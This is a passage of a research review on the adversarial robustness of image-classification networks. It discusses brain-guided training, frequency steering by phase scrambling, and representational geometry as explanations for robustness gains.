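The most detailed test so far began with networks that were already more robust. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of ResNet-18 both to classify pictures and to match the brain activity of people viewing photographs in an fMRI scanner. Most of the training pictures had never been shown to anyone in a scanner, so the researchers first built programs to predict how a brain area would respond to any picture. They built these for seven areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which lies further along the pathway for recognizing objects.

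Guidance from any of the seven areas made a network more robust to adversarial attacks. Later areas generally helped more, and TO helped the most. Control networks guided by random signals, or by predicted responses to the wrong pictures, did not become more robust. The benefit therefore came from information about how the brain represents each picture.

In 2026 Shao and colleagues asked whether a change in frequency reliance explained the gain in robustness. They measured reliance by the share of energy that successful adversarial perturbations had in each octave. They then compared the change in each share with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls.

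| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 for the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image is very high, but it reflects only the rank order of ten networks and doesn't show that the shift was large enough to matter. The correlations also aren't independent, because the shares add up to 100 percent and a rise in one octave forces a fall elsewhere. The result for 7 to 14 cycles per image (p = 0.033) is the least reliable, since it would not be significant after correcting for the six bands tested.

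### Steering a network by scrambling phases

If greater reliance on the human channel had caused the gains, producing the same reliance without brain data should also make a network robust. Shao and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the training pictures with versions in which only one band kept its structure. In the other bands, they scrambled the phases and left the amplitudes alone. The new phase of each grating was

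φ′ = angle of [M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ)]

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ is a random one, and M is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the grating's frequency. With M = 1 the grating stays where it was, and with M = 0 its position is random. With M = 0.5 it moves halfway to the random position. In a picture of a duck treated this way for the human channel, the contours in the middle of the spectrum still line up, but the broad shading and the finest feathers become meaningless clouds and grain.

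Scrambling fills the other frequency bands with misleading structure, so training discourages the network from using them. Shao and colleagues also tried filtering, which only removes those bands, but it shifted reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness.

They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, five times for each condition. In most conditions, they scrambled 30 percent of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50 percent for a strong one. They tested the networks on unscrambled pictures with attacks of seven strengths. The weakest attack could change each pixel by at most 1 step out of 255, and the strongest by at most 7.

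| Structure left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles per image | lower, especially with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with one gradual cut-off | similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with a mixture of cut-offs | similar or slightly higher |
| Either 28–56 or below 3.5, chosen for each picture | lower |
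| Everything except 28–56 | lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 | lower, by a larger amount |

The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended bands. But relying more on the human channel made them easier to fool. Adding low frequencies did not fix this, even though that combination came closest to the frequency profile of the brain-guided networks.

The benefit of low frequencies was small at best. Shao and colleagues report slight gains in their results but elsewhere describe all the steered networks as no more robust than the ordinary one. The condition with a single gradual cut-off is also a poor match for the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues that inspired it. It uses the same 1.5-pixel blur, which halves the amplitude at about 4 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 pictures, 32 pixels wide, but at about 28 on pictures 224 pixels wide.

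### The geometric alternative

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges pictures internally, regardless of which frequencies it uses. The last layers of a network represent each picture as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. Photographs of ducks form one cloud and photographs of pigeons another. If the clouds are compact and far apart, a small change to a duck photograph can't move its point across the boundary between them.

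A network that learns this arrangement will favour features that are stable across pictures of the same thing, such as coarse shape. Greater reliance on certain frequencies would then be a side effect of good geometry. This could explain both the strong correlations and the failure of the steering experiment.

Shao and colleagues measured how far apart each network placed every pair of 1,000 photographs, and compared these distances with those in one person's brain activity. Steering made almost no difference to the match. Only the strong mixture of low-frequency cut-offs improved it slightly, in V1 and a middle area called V4. The brain-guided networks matched the brain better, as expected, because they were trained to do so.

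The 2024 study adds some support by showing that, as a picture changed slightly, the penalty for wrong answers changed more gradually in the guided networks than in ordinary ones, especially with guidance from later areas. But this gradual change is nearly another description of adversarial robustness, so it can't explain much by itself. Shao and colleagues cite better evidence from their earlier work, where giving networks only the coarse geometry of human representations was enough to reproduce the pattern of robustness gains. Researchers still need to find out which geometric properties matter.

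### What the steering experiment leaves open

The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that making a convolutional network rely more on 28 to 56 cycles per image will protect it from adversarial attacks. It is weaker evidence about the human channel, which may lie about an octave lower, because Shao and colleagues did not steer any network specifically towards that lower range. The position of their band is also slightly uncertain, because their formula, read literally, centres it at about 23 cycles per image instead of 40. The measured shift in reliance suggests that this is only an error in the formula.

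The experiment also did not test whether a narrow channel helps. A network can put more weight on one octave but still be vulnerable to noise in all the others. Masking the steered networks would show whether their channels had become narrower.

The case against low frequencies is weaker. Shao and colleagues retrained two of the low-frequency conditions with the recipe used for the brain-guided networks. Reliance on low frequencies shifted two to four times as far as under brain guidance. They contrast this shift with the modest gains in robustness. But the better of the two networks was as robust as the one guided by the lateral-occipital area, one of the later areas, so low-frequency training can match some of the benefit of brain guidance. The argument also assumes that a larger shift should bring a larger gain. Li and colleagues found that too much blur lowers accuracy on corrupted pictures,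 and Gavrikov and Keuper found that adversarially trained networks were most robust to attacks when they relied moderately on low frequencies. The low-frequency networks may have shifted further than is best for robustness.

All the tests used gradient-based attacks, so it is unknown whether the steered networks would be more robust to fog, blur or noise. The results may also differ for vision transformers, larger networks and more than 50 categories. Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures, whereas in the brain the tuning of individual neurons may be part of the anatomy. They acknowledge that a network might need similar constraints built into its design.

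But changing the training pictures can improve robustness. Lu and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained on pictures altered to imitate the development of human vision. Under one standard attack, accuracy was 11 percent for the ordinary networks and 39 percent for the new ones. The new networks were also about twice as accurate under the most severe noise, blur and bad weather. Most of the improvement came from imitating contrast sensitivity. Imitating blurry vision helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather.

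The toy observer is safest when it gives strong signals the most weight, and the contrast step comes close to this by discarding each picture's weakest frequency components. A network that learned to rely on strong components would also appear to prefer low frequencies, because most strong components are low-frequency. No one has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by training some networks on pictures that keep only the strongest components and others on pictures that keep only the lowest frequencies, with equal energy kept in both cases, and comparing the networks' robustness.
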